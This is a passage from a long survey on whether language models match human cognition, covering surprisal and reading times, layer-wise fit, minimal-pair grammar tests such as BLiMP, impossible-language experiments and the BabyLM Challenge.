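For ordinary reading, models' early layers fit people much better than their last layers did. When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared models by their best layer, larger models no longer fit worse than smaller ones, and sometimes fit better. They conclude that earlier work underestimated how human-like large models are.

*The Depth of a Prediction* points out that the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset and then measured its fit on the same data. The models had between 6 and 64 layers, so the larger ones had many more chances to do well by luck, which could exaggerate the advantage of size. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because in most of the large models the majority of inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the model's family. The reversal also persisted on the Natural Stories Maze data and in several languages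 other than English.

Even if we accept the finding, it doesn't show that fit to readers improves with fit to text. The early layers' surprisals resemble those of a bigram model, while the later layers' surprisals come close to those of the best text predictor in the study. So the layers that fit readers still predict text crudely. A psychologist may be glad to find a simple, human-like predictor inside a large model, but using it means discarding most of what makes the model good at predicting text.

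### The reversal depends on what people read

Zhu and colleagues trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with eye-tracking data for three kinds of text. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training.

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
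| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fit readers better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia passages, even though the models and their training were the same for both. Encyclopedia articles are full of names and facts, so Oh and Linzen's account would explain why large models do badly there. A detective novel presumably gives a model fewer chances to use facts that its readers don't know. Models that behaved more like n-gram models fit readers better on the news and the encyclopedia passages, as Michaelov and Levy would expect, but this explanation worked less well for the novel. Genre can't fully explain the difference, since Michaelov and Levy found their pattern in an English novel too.

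None of these gains is large. The best result on the novel cuts the unexplained variance by about 1.5% by the formula above, and the largest model's surprisals cut it by about 0.2% on the encyclopedia passages. The formula is only a rough guide for the more complex regressions that Zhu and colleagues used. Reading times vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to predictability, such as a wandering mind, so even a perfect model of readers' expectations would leave most of the variance unexplained.

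### Other human measurements

Other kinds of human data can favor different models than reading times do. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears and tends to be larger for less predictable words. Michaelov and Levy, who argue for n-gram-like models of reading, cite evidence that stronger language models predict the N400 better than weaker ones. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that a model's later layers usually suit the N400 better than they suit gaze durations. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites a similar split within reading, where early layers fit natural text better and later layers fit grammatically difficult sentences better.

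Evidence from children's word learning bears even less directly on this question. Portillo López collected the typical ages at which Spanish-speaking children learn 225 nouns (16 to 30 months) and tried to predict them from how often adults say the words to children. Frequency predicted the ages well, with a rank correlation of −0.59; children tended to learn common words earlier. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation.

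He then added surprisal from three language models, measured both in a fixed sentence and in real adult speech to children. None of the six measures explained more than an additional 1.1% of the variation, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But surprisal from mGPT, one of the three models, predicted the Chilean adults' reading times, and each additional bit was associated with about 1.3% more time on a word.

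The evidence for this contrast is limited. When Portillo López tested whether surprisal was more strongly linked with reading than with learning, the result depended on which versions he compared. The materials were also very different, and models trained mostly on adult text may not predict well what a two-year-old expects. Still, the results show that a good fit to adult reading is weak evidence that a model captures how children learn words.

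### What follows for each side

People who want to judge models first by their fit to text can reasonably say that a poor fit to readers isn't a fault in a model of text. Learning where Elvis was born, for example, makes a model a better model of the corpus. But they can't use the text score as a substitute for human data, because beyond the turning point, getting better at predicting text can make a model less like a reader.

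Reading times can't measure how much a model has learned about language. Judged by reading times alone, a Pythia model stopped after two billion tokens of training would beat the finished one, and a bigram model would look good even though it can't produce coherent sentences. Anyone who puts human data first also has to specify which data, because gaze durations, Maze times and brain responses don't all favor the same predictions.

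Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, that a model's likeness to people always depends partly on the assumption that connects its output to human behavior. Surprisal theory is one such assumption, and the garden-path results suggest that it is incomplete. The same models could rank differently under a theory that included the time people spend repairing a misreading.

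On the rising part of the curve, the two scores improve together, so loss is still useful for screening out weak models before comparing the rest with readers. The reversal also matters to researchers who use surprisal only to control for predictability while studying something else. Oh and Schuler recommend that they include surprisal from smaller models, because surprisal from the largest model may leave part of the effect of predictability unexplained, and a researcher could mistake that part for a discovery.

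## Do model probabilities match what speakers know about grammar?

A model's probabilities usually agree with speakers' judgments when two sentences mean the same thing and differ in one point of grammar. They agree much less when the sentences are unrelated, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons other than grammar. Linguists disagree about which result better shows what a model has learned.

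### Colorless green ideas

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers accept the first as a sentence and reject the second. Chomsky assumed that neither had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would treat them as equally "remote" from it. He concluded that "grammatical" can't mean "statistically likely".

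Part of this argument has held up poorly. A model that only counts whole sentences can't distinguish two strings it has never seen, but a model that has learned that adjectives usually come before nouns can assign the first a higher probability. Chomsky's own pair is now useless as a test because linguists have quoted it so often that both strings are surely in every large training corpus. Chomsky also predicted that if we ranked strings of the same length by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list", and this prediction has held up better.

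The modern form of the argument comes from Danny Fox and Roni Katzir (2024), who were replying to Ambridge and Blything's *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics* (2024). Ambridge and Blything had argued that models explain better than linguists do why people can say "Someone rolled the ball" but not "Someone laughed the man". Fox and Katzir replied that models are poor theories of human language. One of their reasons, according to *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025), is that models don't distinguish what is correct from what is likely. Katzir had written in 2023 that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to them.

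People can tell an ungrammatical sentence from an unusual one. In the garden-path sentence about the girl and the lamb, "was" surprises most readers, but they accept the sentence once they have worked it out. A language model gives the whole sentence a single probability, and a low probability doesn't show whether the sentence is ungrammatical or only unusual.

### Why a wrong sentence can be more probable

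Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend the study of language models in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, but accept that raw probability is a bad test of grammar. GPT-2 assigns a probability of about 2^−49 to the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" and about 2^−55 to the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired". The grammatical sentence is about 64 times less probable because its words are rarer.

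Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a simple theory of such cases. A writer first chooses a message, then either words it correctly or makes a mistake. If mistakes are rare and each message has one correct wording, then approximately

log p(correct sentence) = log p(message)

log p(sentence with one mistake) = log p(message) + log p(mistake)

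Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message and leaves −log p(mistake). So if two sentences express the same message, the difference between their log-probabilities reflects only the grammar. If they express different messages, the difference between the messages' log-probabilities can easily be larger than the difference a mistake makes. The table shows this with made-up surprisals, where a mistake adds 8 bits.

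| | Correct | With one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Common message | 40 bits | 48 bits |
| Rare message | 50 bits | 58 bits |

Within each row, the correct sentence is 8 bits more probable. But the common message with a mistake is still more probable than the rare message without one. In a real example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

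### Minimal pairs

Researchers therefore test models on minimal pairs. Each pair consists of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in a single feature. A standard example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares its probabilities for "are" and "is". The preceding words are identical, so the subject matter can't favor either verb.

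The example is also hard to solve by counting short sequences. The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular and would go with the wrong verb. An n-gram model would need sequences of five words to connect "keys" with "are", and a researcher can make longer n-grams fail too by putting more words between them.

One verb may still be more common than the other, so researchers also vary the subject and compare the same verb after "key" and after "keys". Futrell and Mahowald report how often GPT-2 gave the grammatical version more probability:

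| Comparison | Grammatical version more probable |
|---|---|
| Plural subject: "are" against "is" | 100% |
| Singular subject: "is" against "are" | 79% |
| "is": singular subject against plural | 100% |
| "are": plural subject against singular | 95% |

People get the verb right in about 85% of such sentences, so GPT-2 compares well with them. But the test is easier than it may seem, because a model can reproduce people's mistakes at their natural rate and still get a perfect score, as long as each mistake is rarer than the correct form. If writers chose the wrong verb 15% of the time, a perfect model of their text would give "are" a probability of 85% and "is" 15%, and would pass.

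Some linguists had expected much less from statistical models. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, Robert Berwick and others doubted in a 2011 paper that recurrent networks, an older design, could ever be much more powerful than bigram models. In 2015 Martin Everaert and others argued that statistical methods couldn't distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" without built-in grammatical structure. A year later, neural networks were beginning to show subject–verb agreement.

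### BLiMP

In 2020 Alex Warstadt and others published BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs for English. A program generated its roughly 67,000 pairs from templates, so some of the sentences are odd. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, and guessing would score 50%.

Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on BLiMP and several similar collections, and report about 80% accuracy on such comparisons. Neither model is close to the best of 2026, so this figure is not an upper limit.

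A good overall score on BLiMP can also come partly from shallow methods. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that a simple n-gram model does fairly well on some parts of the benchmark, though not as well as a neural model. BLiMP doesn't explicitly control for how often short sequences of words occur. If a pair contrasted "these cats" with "these cat", a model could choose correctly just by counting how often the words appear together. Scores on sentences like the one about the keys and the cabinet are better evidence that a model has learned more than which words tend to occur near each other.

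Minimal pairs can also show whether models agree with people about how bad a mistake is. Hu and colleagues used sentences from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, which English speakers had rated one at a time on a seven-point scale. When the two ratings in a pair were further apart, the model's two log-probabilities tended to be further apart too. They found the same with sentences from a Chinese syntax textbook. Their theory predicts that this agreement should weaken as the two sentences differ more in meaning. The English data showed this, but the Chinese data didn't clearly show it.

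BLiMP tests a model's fit to human data, using acceptability judgments rather than reading times. Linguists decide which sentence in each pair is acceptable. The test uses the same probabilities as cross-entropy, but it doesn't measure fit to text, and a model with lower loss can do worse on it if the model has improved on other things.

### Could a cutoff separate good sentences from bad?

Evelina Leivada and her co-authors object that speakers can reject a sentence without comparing it to another. They argue that if probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should all have probabilities above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it.

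No such level can exist for raw probability, even in a perfect model. The string "Snails died the old" has a probability of 2^−49. A model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^49 strings can be at least that probable. But English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and nearly all of them must be less probable than this ungrammatical string.

Dividing by length avoids that problem, so Hu and colleagues tried it, along with corrections for how common the words are. They pooled the sentences from five English datasets and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence would outscore a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. A score no better than chance would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Correcting for length helped a little, but the result never rose above 0.75.

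Their theory predicts this overlap, since unrelated sentences carry messages of very different probability. The theory is a good defense of minimal pairs, but accepting it means conceding Chomsky's point about the list. Hu and colleagues also raise a puzzle. Models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet their probabilities are poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in a mixed set. These facts are compatible because, to write grammatically, a model only has to avoid the errors possible at each step of the sentence it is writing.

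### Cold water, cold tears and cold laptops

A further experiment tests whether ungrammatical sentences have a distinctive surprisal. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, wrote 50 sentences ending in a common phrase, and four altered versions of each:

- Common: John was craving a glass of cold water.
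- Less common: John was craving a glass of cold beer.
- Ungrammatical: John was craving a glass of water cold.
- Pragmatically odd: John was craving a glass of cold tears.
- Semantically odd: John was craving a glass of cold laptops.

They predicted that if probability were a proxy for grammar, the ungrammatical version would raise surprisal the most. It didn't in any of the eight models they tested. Phrases like "cold laptops" raised surprisal significantly more than the word-order errors in all eight. "Cold tears" raised it about as much as the errors in seven models, and more in the eighth.

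High surprisal alone therefore can't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. Leivada and colleagues compare using it this way to diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder with a life satisfaction questionnaire. If we already know that one of two people has the disorder, that person will probably score lower, but a low score by itself could have many causes.

The result is much weaker evidence against minimal pairs. "A glass of cold laptops" is a very improbable message, so Hu and colleagues would also expect it to get a very low probability. Comparing "cold water" with "water cold" holds the message fixed, and there all eight models gave the ungrammatical sentences significantly higher surprisal than the well-formed ones with less common words. Leivada and colleagues agree that models can tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones "to a good degree", but they deny that the probabilities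 reveal why a sentence is bad.

### Asking the model

Researchers can also test a model's grammar by asking it whether sentences are grammatical. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Leivada did this with three models. They reported low accuracy, answers that changed when they repeated the question, and a bias toward "yes".

Hu and colleagues think this method underestimates models. The question "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests a model's grasp of the word "grammatical" and its ability to answer questions, as well as its grammar. A model trained on text without that word could have perfect command of English and still fail. An earlier group led by Jennifer Hu had therefore measured the probabilities models assigned to minimal pairs instead, and reported in 2024 that these agreed with human judgments on important constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that Hu's group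 was holding models to an easier standard than people.

The two sides use different human standards. Dentella and Leivada compare models with people's answers to the same question about the same single sentence. Hu's side uses people's judgments of which sentence in a pair is more acceptable, and by how much. But the people in the *Linguistic Inquiry* data rated each sentence alone, and the researchers compared the pairs afterward by subtracting one rating from the other. So Leivada is right that the treatment was unequal, since only the models had a comparison sentence.

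How much a model's wrong answers about grammaticality matter depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can judge sentences as a linguist's informant does, then asking it is the right test, and wrong answers count against the claim even if the model's probabilities are good. But wrong answers are only weak evidence against the claim that training on text has taught a model to handle agreement. The evidence is weaker still for a base model, which may continue the text instead of answering the question.

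Some of the questions are also hard for people. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer one from a 2025 paper by Elliot Murphy, Leivada and others. The question defines "glart" as a word for a group of aliens and for the action of pleasing, then asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald admit they picked an extreme example. When they put the question to the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude, they judged the replies "linguistically excellent". The low accuracy of 2023 may be weak evidence about the post-trained models of late 2026, but one difficult question isn't a systematic retest.

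### Does training on strings limit a model to strings?

Many critics think a system that learns from strings of words could never acquire a grammar, so the details of these tests don't matter. The commentary *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), by Bolhuis and others, contrasts such systems with human language, which it attributes to a mental system that "recursively generates hierarchical thought structures". In a hierarchical structure, words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases, so "the keys to the cabinet" is a unit whose main word is "keys".

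Futrell and Mahowald call this line of thought the "String Statistics Strawman". In their reconstruction, it runs as follows:

1. Language is a system that generates sentences from structures.
2. Language models learn from the statistics of strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics can't capture language in the sense of step 1.
4. So language models don't model language in that sense.

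They reply that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a learner can learn from strings and still represent more than strings. Children learn to speak from sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only patterns of sound. Modern networks are also very different from the word-counting models that Chomsky's argument defeats.

Futrell and Mahowald support this with an experiment by Kabir Ahuja and others (2025), who trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. Such text fits equally well with a rule that the verb agrees with its subject and a rule that it agrees with the noun just before it. The researchers then tested sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules require different verb forms. The networks made the verb agree with the subject, as people do, although they had never seen a case that required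 it. An earlier study had found that recurrent networks learned a rule based on word order when trained to turn statements into questions. Ahuja's group got networks to learn a rule based on sentence structure from the same data by changing the training objective, so what a network learns depends on that objective as well as on the text.

Other evidence suggests that models and speakers differ. A commentary by Murphy, Paolo Morosi, Leivada and Andrew Nevins cites work on sentences like "What did she fix?", where "what" is linked to the object position after the verb. In that work, models trained on English and Norwegian generalized differently from people about where such links are allowed. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models' grammatical analyses can be wrong and don't always generalize as people's do.

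Their reply answers Bolhuis and others, who argue from what kind of thing a language model is, but it only partly answers Fox and Katzir. A probabilistic grammar, which builds sentences from rules and gives each rule a probability, shows how far the reply succeeds. A string has a probability above zero if the rules can build it, however strange it is, and zero if they can't. A single system can therefore be probabilistic and still separate incorrect strings from merely unlikely ones.

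But today's language models give every string some probability, so a probability of zero can't mark the ungrammatical ones. If models distinguish ungrammatical strings from unlikely ones, they must do so in their internal states. Futrell and Mahowald cite studies that find grammatical structure in those states and show that changing it changes the output. This is good evidence that models represent phrases and subjects, but not yet evidence that they represent a sentence being ungrammatical separately from its being unlikely, the distinction Fox and Katzir care about. Minimal pairs don't settle the matter either, because the researcher removes the differences in likelihood before the model sees the sentences.

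The remaining disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. According to Hu and colleagues, Fox and Katzir accept that probability can be informative about grammar in some cases. Futrell and Mahowald say that models don't replace linguistic theories, which was Fox and Katzir's main point against Ambridge and Blything.

### Impossible languages

Leivada and colleagues use "impossible" for sentences that break the rules of a particular language. "Water cold" is impossible in English, but Spanish and Italian usually put the adjective after the noun. In a stronger sense, an impossible language is one that no human community could have because it conflicts with the way people learn. The usual example is a language with a rule that depends on counting, such as "put the word for 'not' third after the verb". Linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that the rules of real languages apply to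 phrases and never depend on counting positions.

In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If models learn grammar rules based on counting words as easily as they learn English, they apparently lack whatever biases shaped human languages.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested this in *Mission* (2024) by making impossible versions of English and training a separate GPT-2 model on each. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, others reversed them, and others moved a verb's ending a fixed distance to the right. Moving the ending four words, for instance, turned "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" into "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". They compared the models' perplexity on 10,000 test sentences as training went on.

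Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length. The reversed languages had perplexities much closer to that of normal English. Displacing the endings changed perplexity very little, but the normal version still had the lowest. Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does have biases that favor real languages.

Reversing every sentence, or shuffling it by a fixed rule that can be undone, doesn't change its probability. The altered text has the same entropy as the original, so a perfect model would predict both equally well. Any difference in how well a model predicts them must come from the model's limits, which the experiment is supposed to measure. But if the words are shuffled randomly, no model can predict their order, and ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders. High perplexity on randomly shuffled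 text is therefore not evidence of a human-like bias.

Tim Hunter (2025) found a different problem, which Leivada and colleagues describe. The ending is next to its verb in the normal version but four words away in the impossible one, so the comparison mixes up counting with distance. A fairer control would also move the ending away from the verb, but by a rule based on phrases, such as placing it after the object. Hunter's objection shows only that this test couldn't detect the human preference in models, not that models lack it.

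### Attempts to repeat the result

Ziv and colleagues extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and on six altered versions of that text. If models favor real languages, perplexity should on average be lower for the real version than for the altered one. It was lower in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892).

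The results behind the total varied widely by alteration. When the researchers swapped neighboring words throughout each sentence, the real language did better in eight of nine cases. When they reversed whole sentences, or swapped only the first and third words, it did better in just two of nine. These changes leave most neighboring words together, so a model that relies on nearby words would lose little. Many of the paired learning curves almost coincide, and the count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a clear one.

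They also tested whether the real languages as a group stood apart from the impossible ones, and found that they did not. Each language clustered with its own altered versions, and real Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every impossible version of the other seven languages. This second test provides weaker evidence because other differences between languages, such as how many forms their words take, can also affect perplexity.

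The two groups used different tokenizers, training data and training settings, and Ziv and colleagues concede that these choices could have affected the results. They add that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend so much on such choices. Xiulin Yang and others (2025) got results between those of the two groups. GPT-2 tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but it had a lower perplexity on an impossible version of Italian than on Italian itself.

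Larger models might behave differently. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher perplexity is on altered English than on normal English. The table shows some of their results.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +34% | +39% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58% | +37% | +22% | +17% |
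| Partial reversal | +10% | +7% | +6% | +3% |
| Marker four words late | +33% | +13% | +2% | +1% |

They conclude that larger models master impossible languages by relying on meaning instead of grammar. They attribute the exception, the random shuffle, to the loss of meaning, but its unpredictable order would be enough for the gap to persist.

The effect of size is less clear than it looks in the table. The billion-parameter models had already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, and Jia and colleagues only fine-tuned them on the altered English. Such a model mostly has to learn how the new text differs from English, which is easier than learning an impossible language from scratch. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. Still, the results don't support the idea that a strong model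 will reject impossible languages.

Futrell and Mahowald no longer think much depends on whether a model can learn only human languages. They argue that a model that can learn others can still be informative about language, and that the pattern of what it learns easily is more interesting than whether it passes or fails. They also doubt that people would pass. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and others, volunteers learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real language.

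Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite purpose, as evidence that people's brains use different regions for possible and impossible languages. Musso's volunteers already spoke a language, which makes them more like Jia's fine-tuned models than like a GPT-2 trained from scratch. A model that learns both kinds of language equally well may be behaving like the volunteers if the human standard is how quickly people learn, but perplexity curves can't show whether it meets a standard based on which brain regions people use.

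## Why should human cognition come first?

Many researchers care about language models mainly for what they might reveal about people. They can give three separate reasons for judging a model first by its likeness to human cognition:

- Language is a capacity of speakers, and texts are only the traces it leaves.
- Many different mechanisms could produce the same text, and data about people can tell them apart.
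- A model that serves as a theory of the mind is worthless if it is unlike a mind.

These reasons are independent, so a critic who answers one of them still has to deal with the others.

### Texts as traces

A person who speaks English still knows it while asleep. On Chomsky's view, that knowledge is the language, and speech and writing are evidence of it. A language model could therefore fit text perfectly without having that knowledge.

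Writing is also a rather incomplete record of language. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition*, an anonymized manuscript, cites a count of 7,168 living languages, only 4,178 of which use a writing system. No sign language has a widely used written form. Text also omits intonation and gesture, and most text leaves out how people take turns and clear up misunderstandings. But these gaps count against text corpora more than against Mańczak's view, because his definition of language included everything people say. A large enough collection of recordings could hold much of what writing omits.

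Children who go beyond what they hear or see are a bigger problem for him. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman describe how deaf children at a school in Nicaragua created a sign language, with each new group of pupils adding structure missing from the signing they learned from. For instance, the second group, unlike the first, used positions in space to show that signs referred to the same thing. A model that fit the first group's signing perfectly would have predicted that the second group would sign the same way.

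This is good evidence that a language depends on more than the utterances a learner meets, but it doesn't follow that every language model is a model of the capacity behind those utterances. In another commentary, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman ask whether the patterns that language models find are in linguistic outputs or in cognition. Borchmann could answer that the patterns he is concerned with are in the outputs, and leave the study of the capacity to psychologists. The argument works only against someone who says that a model of text is also a model of what speakers know.

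### Different mechanisms, same output

Philip Resnik, a computational linguist who also replied to Futrell and Mahowald, uses the Fibonacci sequence to show how two mechanisms can produce the same result. Each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. One program works forward from the start and remembers the last two numbers. Another works out both earlier numbers from scratch, and does the same for each of those. Both give 832,040 as the 30th number, but the first program needs 28 additions and the second needs 832,039. Anyone could easily tell the programs apart by timing them, even though their answers are the same.

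Like reading times, the order in which people learn words is evidence that finished text doesn't contain. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point out that children's early words include a disproportionate number of concrete nouns. Verbs and adjectives follow, and words like "the" and "of" come last, although they are the most common words children hear. Language models learn in roughly the opposite order. Early in training, their output is full of "the", commas and periods. A child and a model might therefore produce similar sentences despite clearly having learned to do so in different ways.

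Human data can still only rule out some models, not identify the right one. Bigram statistics predict gaze durations well, but they cover only pairs of adjacent words and so can't explain how people understand a novel. Interpreting reading times also requires a linking theory, such as surprisal theory, just as timing a program reveals little about how it works unless one knows how long an addition takes.

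### What must a theory of the mind share with a mind?

Resnik holds that a scientific model must contain parts and relationships that correspond to those in the real system. Medical researchers choose laboratory animals on this basis, so the right animal depends on the disease. They use mice to study how tumors form because mice share the relevant genetic pathways with people, and ferrets to study influenza because ferret lungs work like ours.

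The example supports the third argument but also limits it. A ferret differs from a person in most respects, but that doesn't matter to someone studying influenza. So a model is worthless as a theory only if it differs from people in the respects the theory is about. A psychologist studying how expectations affect reading speed might reasonably use a network that learned in an inhuman way, provided its expectations roughly matched people's, but a psychologist studying how children learn could not.

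### Cognitive plausibility

Cognitive plausibility is how closely a model's learning, input and processing could resemble a person's. Psychologists who want to use language models to model people set three main conditions.

**The model should learn in a way that people could.** Simple models that count which words occur together meet this standard fairly well because they resemble Hebbian learning, in which associations grow stronger with repeated experience. Transformers learn by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors. Some psychologists find this acceptable because people also learn from mistakes. Others object that networks trained this way can abruptly lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Post-training on people's ratings is harder to defend, since children rarely get explicit corrections and are known to respond little to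 the ones they do get.

**The model should learn from an amount of language that a person could encounter.** Estimates of how much adult English speakers have heard or read range from about 200 million words for a 20-year-old who rarely reads to 2 billion for an avid reader over 60. Llama 3's training text was thousands of times longer than the avid reader's total.

**The researcher shouldn't assume that text contains all of a word's meaning.** A model can learn from text that lemons are sour, but it connects "sour" only to other words, while people also connect it to a taste. Unlike the other conditions, this one restricts what a researcher may claim, so a researcher can meet it without changing the model, by presenting it as an account of what people learn from language alone.

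A program that counts word pairs in 200 million words of conversation could satisfy all three conditions, but it couldn't write a coherent paragraph. Plausibility is therefore only part of the human standard. It helps researchers decide which models are worth comparing with people, but they still have to make the comparison.

### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is meant to meet the condition on the amount of language. Wilcox (2025), one of its organizers, says the aim is to train models on the amount of data available to a typical human learner. The main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) compares the data to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years.

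Entrants can assemble their own training text or use the organizers' corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list roughly these contents for the larger version:

| Source | Millions of words |
|---|---|
| Conversations with young children | 29 |
| Children's stories | 26 |
| Movie subtitles | 20 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 |
| Other recorded dialogue | 9 |

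The limit on words does not restrict how often a model may read them. The organizers set no limit on repetition in the first two competitions, reasoning that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. In 2025 they capped total reading at ten times the size of the corpus. Charpentier and colleagues explain that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and favor teams with more computing power. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same limits for 2026, which are 100 million words of reading in the small track and a billion in the large one, or 130 years of experience if 100 million words are 13 years.

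In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) think the organizers never justified the assumption about memory. They also found that the winning systems often trained on text very unlike what children hear. The 2024 winner took a third of its text from the BabyLM corpus, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style writing. Only about 10% of its text was speech to children. Another language model wrote Cosmopedia, so the winner benefited indirectly from far more than 100 million words. The 2025 winner in the small track used no speech to children at all.

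The winning models' designs raise similar doubts. Many of these models learn partly or entirely by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener can't use words that haven't been spoken yet.

The best entries in the 2025 competition mostly changed the network's design or the training objective. The most popular idea, giving the model easier text first, as a child would get it, was less effective. Entries beat the organizers' baselines in the small track and in a new track where the model could learn from a larger model's feedback. Bazin and colleagues conclude more generally that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text usually do worse than people on grammar tests, and that making the text more childlike has had mixed effects on scores.

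The 2025 competition also added tests of likeness to people. One correlates a model's surprisals with reading times. Another compares the order in which a model learns words with the ages at which children learn them. A third checks whether a model's preferences among possible past tenses of invented verbs, such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" for "veed", match people's. Although the competition was built around human learning, the organizers ranked systems separately for these tests and for ordinary language tasks, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes.

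The competition has since expanded beyond English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises two deeper problems with small training sets. The first is that a good enough learner with unlimited text would end up close to the corpus distribution whatever its design, but with a child's supply of text, the result depends heavily on the network's design and training settings. Someone would have to show that these resemble a child's. The second is that the approach may confuse what children hear with how adults process language. Both problems are serious for predicting adult reading times. The first matters less to someone who studies learning,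 because that person wants to know how a learner's design affects what it learns from limited data.

### Skeptics who accept the human standard

Some critics agree that language models should be judged by their likeness to human cognition, and say that today's models fail that test. *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Katzir, 2023) replies to Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that models such as GPT-3 are better theories of human language than anything Chomsky's tradition has produced. Katzir says this would be like discovering that a new drone had accidentally solved a problem about how birds fly.

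Katzir's basic test is that a model should behave like people after training on the same amount of language. He considers this a weak requirement, since a model could pass and still work very differently from a person. His main example is a rule the linguist John Ross described in 1967. English speakers can say "the woman that Mary met and that John talked to", where both verbs are missing their object. They can't say "the woman that Mary met and that John talked to Ed", where only the first verb is missing its object. In April 2023 GPT-4 preferred the wrong version of a longer sentence like this, and he reports that four other models also failed to handle the rule.

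A chatbot's stated opinion is weak evidence, and a newer model may well answer correctly. Katzir has a good reply to the second point, that a model learning the rule from trillions of words doesn't show that anyone could learn it from the amount a child hears. A large model's failure on his test is therefore stronger evidence than a success, which is reasonable if more text generally helps. Katzir's reply also means that BabyLM models are much better subjects for his test than the latest commercial ones.

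Katzir's second argument is about patterns across languages. Suppose English had a word "gleeb", and "gleeb boys smoke" were true exactly when there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" can express this meaning, but words like "every" and "most" never seem to have such meanings in any known language. Linguists attribute patterns like this to biases people are born with, and Katzir says language models have no biases that would produce them.

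Katzir's third argument has held up less well. People often fail at first to understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but many get it with more time. They know the rule but struggle to apply it. When GPT-3.5 misread a similar sentence, Katzir told it to think longer, and it still failed. He concluded that a model's mistakes always come from faulty knowledge. But reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released the following year, often do succeed by working for longer. This undermines the claim that extra time doesn't help a language model, though it doesn't show that these models' difficulties are like people's.

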